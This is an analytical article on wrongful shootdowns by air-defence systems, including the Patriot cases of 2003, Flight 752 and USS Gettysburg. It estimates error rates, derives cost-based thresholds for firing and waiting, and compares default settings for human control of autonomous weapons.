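| RAF Tornado, 2003 | Self-defence against anti-radiation missiles | Not published | Crew | Software labelled it an anti-radiation missile | Headquarters reachable only through another battery | About 1 minute | 2 killed |
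| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Not published | Automatic, with launchers on standby | Probably the software, after an order to ready the launchers | Software labelled it a ballistic missile | Batteries in contact, but tracks not matched with a radar aircraft's | Seconds | 1 killed |
| INS Hanit, 2006 | No known ban on firing | Interceptors off | Nobody | Crew did not recognise the missile | Captain not told that the interceptors were off | 20 seconds | 4 sailors killed |
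| Flight 752, 2020 | No firing without approval | Manual | Operator | Misaligned launcher; airliner taken for a cruise missile | Request for approval did not arrive | 20 seconds after the request | 176 killed |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Not published | No sign of automatic mode | Captain | Jets taken for anti-ship missiles | Faulty IFF; calls to stop ignored or unheard | Seconds; 92 between shots | One jet lost, nobody killed |

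### Patterns and exceptions

A person made the final decision in five of the six wrongful shootdowns. The exception is probably the Navy F/A-18, and even there an officer gave the order that let the software fire.

Once people had misidentified their target, their orders generally allowed them to shoot. Flight 752 is different because the Iranian operator needed approval before firing at any target and fired without it.

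Four of the six shootdowns began when a person or a system misidentified an aircraft as a missile. Classifying a target as a missile usually loosens the rules for firing, as it did in the Tornado's case. The Vincennes crew and the F-15 pilots knew they were looking at aircraft, but were wrong about whose they were. A missing IFF reply misled several of the shooters, while a reply the Vincennes crew did receive contributed to their mistake.

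Poor communications contributed to most of the incidents, but better links are not a sure remedy. The Patriot batteries that tracked the F/A-18 could talk to their command post, and sharing a mistake made everyone more confident in it. More time may not help either, since the F-15 pilots had eight minutes and Stark's crew had nine.

The crews' expectations fit the outcomes better. Most of the crews who shot down friendly or civilian aircraft were expecting an attack, while the crews of Stark and Hanit expected none and did not fire at real missiles. This pattern also has exceptions. The crews of two Patriot batteries expected missiles in April 2003 and still doubted their displays. *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft* (Abraham, 2026) describes a naval exercise in May 2020 in which an Iranian warship accidentally hit the support vessel Konarak and killed 19 sailors,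 though no enemy was attacking.

A list of failures leaves out the times when nothing went wrong, but the 2003 war in Iraq provides a rough count of those.

### How often was Patriot wrong?

The two Patriot shootdowns were 18 per cent of the American crews' 11 engagements. They were also one wrongful engagement per 20,500 sorties, since the coalition flew 41,000. A far lower rate is also defensible. If each of the 60 batteries that the Defense Science Board counted had been able to observe every sortie, there would have been 2.46 million chances for a mistake, and fewer than one in a million led to a wrongful engagement.

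These figures are compatible because they measure different things. A pilot wants to know the risk on one flight, which was about 1 in 20,500. A crew deciding whether to believe a display needs to know what share of the tracks that look like targets really are targets. That share depends on how many enemy missiles there are as well as how good the system is.

The next table extends the earlier example of 100 Iraqi missiles. The error rate and the air traffic stay the same, so there are always two wrongful engagements.

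| Enemy missiles engaged | Wrongful engagements | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |

Patriot is equally accurate in every row. Fewer friendly flights would have the same effect as more missiles. With nine missiles and a tenth of the traffic, the expected share of wrongful engagements would also be about 2 per cent.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. With attacks this frequent, a missile label aboard Gettysburg would probably have deserved more trust than one shown to a Patriot crew in Kuwait, if the equipment had been equally reliable. The cruiser's faulty IFF reduced that advantage, but nobody has published the counts needed to calculate by how much.

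The 18 per cent figure also combines two labels with very different records. American crews engaged ten targets labelled as ballistic missiles, of which nine were ballistic missiles and one was an aircraft. They engaged only one target labelled as an anti-radiation missile, and it was an aircraft. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but it is a good reason not to use the same default for both labels.

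All of these numbers are uncertain. With only two events, a standard 95 per cent interval for the error rate runs from about one in 169,000 sorties to one in 5,700. At 100 enemy missiles, the wrong share could then be from 0.2 to 7 per cent. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, but a system that engages only two-thirds of such missiles on average could also engage all nine by luck.

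The interval assumes independent mistakes and unchanged conditions, but the same type of system made both mistakes, and commanders changed the launcher settings after the first. Many sorties may never have come within range of a battery. The count also leaves out the times when a crew saw a wrong label and held fire, so wrong labels were more common than wrong shots.

### How sure should a crew be?

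Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, *W* the cost of a wrongful shootdown, and *M* the cost of letting a real attack through. If the crew fires, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If it holds fire, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Firing is better when:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *W* / *M*

The left side is the odds that the target is hostile, so a crew should fire when those odds exceed the harm of a wrongful shootdown divided by the harm of a missed attack. The rule still holds if interceptors sometimes miss, provided they are as likely to hit a friendly aircraft as an enemy.

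The next table measures both harms in deaths. The 37 deaths are from the Stark and the 290 are from Flight 655. The 1,000 is an assumed death toll for a chemical warhead landing among troops, and the 0.5 is an assumed average of one death for every two hits by an anti-radiation missile.

| What the crew thinks it sees | What else it might be | Deaths if the shot is wrong | Deaths if a real attack gets through | Fire if the chance it is hostile is above |
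|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | Two-seat fighter | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Anti-ship missile | Two-seat fighter | 2 | 37 | 5% |
| Anti-radiation missile | Two-seat fighter | 2 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Attacking fighter | Airliner | 290 | 37 | 89% |

In Iraq, a ballistic missile label was right nine times out of ten, far above the 0.2 per cent needed to justify firing. On these assumptions, firing at the track that turned out to be Nathan White's F/A-18 followed a reasonable policy, though the result was terrible. Firing at what the other battery took to be an anti-radiation missile required much stronger evidence.

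But the 80 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption behind it. A battery that loses its radar cannot stop ballistic missiles, and if that loss would lead to 20 more deaths on average, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. A crew would still need some reason to think that Iraq was using such missiles.

Deaths are also an incomplete measure of harm. A commander may give civilian lives extra weight, or worry that a mistaken shot will start a war, as American officers did in the Gulf in 1987. The laws of war require attackers to take feasible steps to verify their targets, whatever the expected number of deaths.

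Commanders cannot realistically expect a frightened crew to do this calculation. The crew's display shows a label rather than a probability, and few people could tell a 5 per cent chance from a 20 per cent one in under a minute. Commanders have to do most of the calculation beforehand, when they choose the default.

### When is it worth waiting?

A crew can also wait for more information. Let *c* be the share of friendly aircraft that an extra check would identify in time, and *d* the share of real attacks that would get through because of the delay. If the check never clears a real attacker by mistake, the expected cost of checking first and then firing at anything not cleared is:

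(1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*) × *W* + *p* × *d* × *M*

This is lower than the cost of firing at once when:

*c* / *d* > [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*M* / *W*)

Checking is therefore most valuable when the label is doubtful, a mistake would do serious harm and the delay is fairly safe. The simulated test mentioned earlier, in which waiting 60 seconds cut friendly fire by 86 per cent, gives a rough value for *c*. The test involved aircraft, not missiles, so the results below are only illustrative.

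- **Ballistic missile, nine times as likely to be real as false.** Checking first is better only if the delay lets through fewer than about one real missile in 5,000. A 60-second wait would do much worse than that against a missile that leaves the crew 90 seconds.
- **Anti-ship missile, as likely to be real as false.** Checking is better if the delay lets through fewer than about one real missile in 22.
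- **Anti-radiation missile, as likely to be real as false.** Checking is always better than firing at once. It is also better than never firing, as long as the delay lets through fewer than 44 per cent of real missiles.

The result for anti-radiation missiles agrees with the RAF Board of Inquiry's finding that a delay would probably have led the system to reclassify the Tornado.

Waiting often does no harm at first. If the crew can fire 20 seconds later and still hit the target, they can use that time to check what the target is, although they may lose the chance of a second shot if the first misses. Checks made before a threat appears are better still. Somebody could have matched the Patriot batteries' tracks with those of the early-warning aircraft that had White's jet marked as friendly, without delaying any shot at a real missile.

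### Five ways to set the default

Designers of autonomous weapons can build these considerations into the default in several ways, which they can also combine.

| Default | Incident that best supports it | Main cost in a mass attack | Incident it would probably not have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire depends on target type, area and threat level | RAF Tornado | Targets outside the automatic category wait for approval | Navy F/A-18, labelled a ballistic missile |
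| Permission expires to hold | USS Gettysburg | Somebody must renew it during the attack | RAF Tornado, because hold permits self-defence |
| Separate confirmation for arming and firing | Navy F/A-18 | Seconds lost for each shot or group of shots | Flight 655, because the crew did confirm the order |
| Hold fire if communications fail | Flight 752 | Jamming can disarm the defence | Navy F/A-18, because the batteries were in contact |
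| A tested stop order | USS Gettysburg | A mistaken stop lets real missiles through | RAF Tornado, because nobody outside the battery knew in time |

#### Target type, area and threat level

The thresholds favour automatic fire at ballistic missiles and a human decision on most other tracks. Hawley supports the same approach on human factors grounds, arguing that trust in automation should depend on the situation and that crews should develop it by learning from experience when the system is reliable.

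Area matters because friendly aircraft are much more common in some places than in others. A weapon could require a second source of identification inside the safe return corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended. This rule might well have saved the Tornado. But an enemy who learned of a corridor could send missiles along it.

The threat level should matter too, because a missile label is more likely to be right when more missiles are in the air. But a system that raises its threat level whenever its radar shows more missiles would be dangerous. Echo Battery's radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and they were probably all friendly aircraft. A change in threat level should depend on something other than the battery's own tracks, such as another sensor's report of a launch.

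Each extra setting is also another thing people can get wrong, so a few settings that everyone understands may be safer than a dozen that fit the threat more precisely. Stark's captain was mistaken about one gun. Hawley warns that automation often leaves operators with less to do but more status indicators to watch.

#### Permission that expires

Commanders often loosen a default during an attack, and someone has to remember to tighten it afterwards. Under this option, the standing order would return to weapons hold and the machine to semi-automatic mode after, say, two hours, unless someone renewed the permission. Gettysburg fired when people were unsure whether the Houthi attack had ended, and an expiry time would have forced someone to ask.

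The Gettysburg case is fairly weak support, however, because a return to weapons hold would have mattered only until the crew decided that the jets were missiles.

The best argument for making permissions expire comes from research on vigilance. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to watch closely for hours while nothing happens. Having to renew a permission makes them reconsider it at set times, though if they renew it every two hours for months, they may start to do so without thinking.

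Stark and Hanit show the danger of an expiry that nobody notices. The system should therefore warn the crew before the permission expires, and it should never switch itself off, because in semi-automatic mode it would at least keep tracking targets and recommending shots. If the permission is due to expire during a confirmed attack, a short automatic extension would avoid distracting the crew.

#### Separate confirmation for arming and firing

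White's death is the clearest case for this option. If firing had required a separate action, the order to ready the launchers would not have launched a missile.

In a mass attack, a crew could confirm targets as a group instead of one at a time. One five-second confirmation for 20 similar tracks on ballistic paths delays the last shot by five seconds. The risk is that the group includes a friendly aircraft, so the system should leave out any track that differs from the rest.

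A second confirmation is useful only if it brings in new information. If two people would each catch 80 per cent of wrong labels, 4 per cent of the errors would get past both if their judgements were independent, but up to 20 per cent would if they read the same screen and believed the same false report. Aboard Vincennes, one officer confirmed the order aloud and the captain turned a key, but both had heard the false report that the aircraft was descending.

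Designers could make the second person more independent by hiding the computer's label until that person has made a judgement. The West Point cadets worked in this order and rarely switched to a wrong answer. But a radar track gives a person much less to judge than a picture of an aircraft does, so the method needs testing with air defence crews.

The crew's skill also matters. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", since the crew will approve whatever the system recommends. In his 2007 review, he says the Army assumed Patriot operators would compensate for the software's known errors but never tested that assumption. Exercises with false tracks could test that assumption and any confirmation step.

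#### When communications fail

A lock in the launcher would have enforced the rule that Iran's operator broke, but an enemy could then stop the launcher from firing by jamming its link to headquarters. One compromise is to vary the lock by target. A weapon that lost contact could still fire automatically at ballistic missiles, where delay is most dangerous, but would need a release from headquarters to fire at anything that might be an aircraft. This would have stopped the launch at Flight 752, which the operator took for a cruise missile. But it would also let real cruise missiles through whenever the link was down.

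The reason for the link failure also matters. If an enemy is jamming the link, an attack is more likely and the crew has more reason to fire. If the crew's own side has overloaded the network, as Canada's investigators suspected with Flight 752, the silence is almost no evidence about the target. A system that could distinguish these causes would give its operators useful evidence, although an enemy might try to make jamming look like an ordinary fault.

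Loss of network connectivity remained a problem after the 2003 war. Hawley lists this among the conditions that led to simulated friendly fire in the Army's 2006 test of new Patriot software. Tests of a new weapon should cut its link during an engagement as well as before the test begins.

#### A stop order that people have tested

Gettysburg fired its second shot 92 seconds after the first, which is the main argument for a fast stop order. The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 may be a similar case. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a press report that one Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles and hit all three jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. All six crew survived. If the report is right, a quick stop after the first hit could have saved two aircraft, though the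 intervals between the shots are not public.

A stop order can work even after launch, since a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight. But Hawley explains that people monitoring an automated system tend to be slow to notice problems and slow to take back control. A stop button is therefore of little use to a crew that has never practised using it under pressure.

To test whether operators can stop the system, an exercise could include a false friendly-fire call without warning and measure the time until the last weapon stopped. For a ship in Gettysburg's position, anything over 92 seconds would have been too slow to save the second jet from attack. Asking operators whether they could stop the system is a poorer test because, as Hawley points out in his 2007 review, people unfamiliar with a new function often do not know what they are missing, so their questionnaire answers can be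 misleading.

Stopping all fire would be dangerous in a mass attack. If a missile arrived every ten seconds, a 30-second pause would leave about three of them to other defences. A narrower order could stop fire only at tracks near the reported mistake, or only at those without a clear ballistic path. The order would also need to reach the weapon directly, without depending on one officer who might hesitate, as the battle watch captain did.
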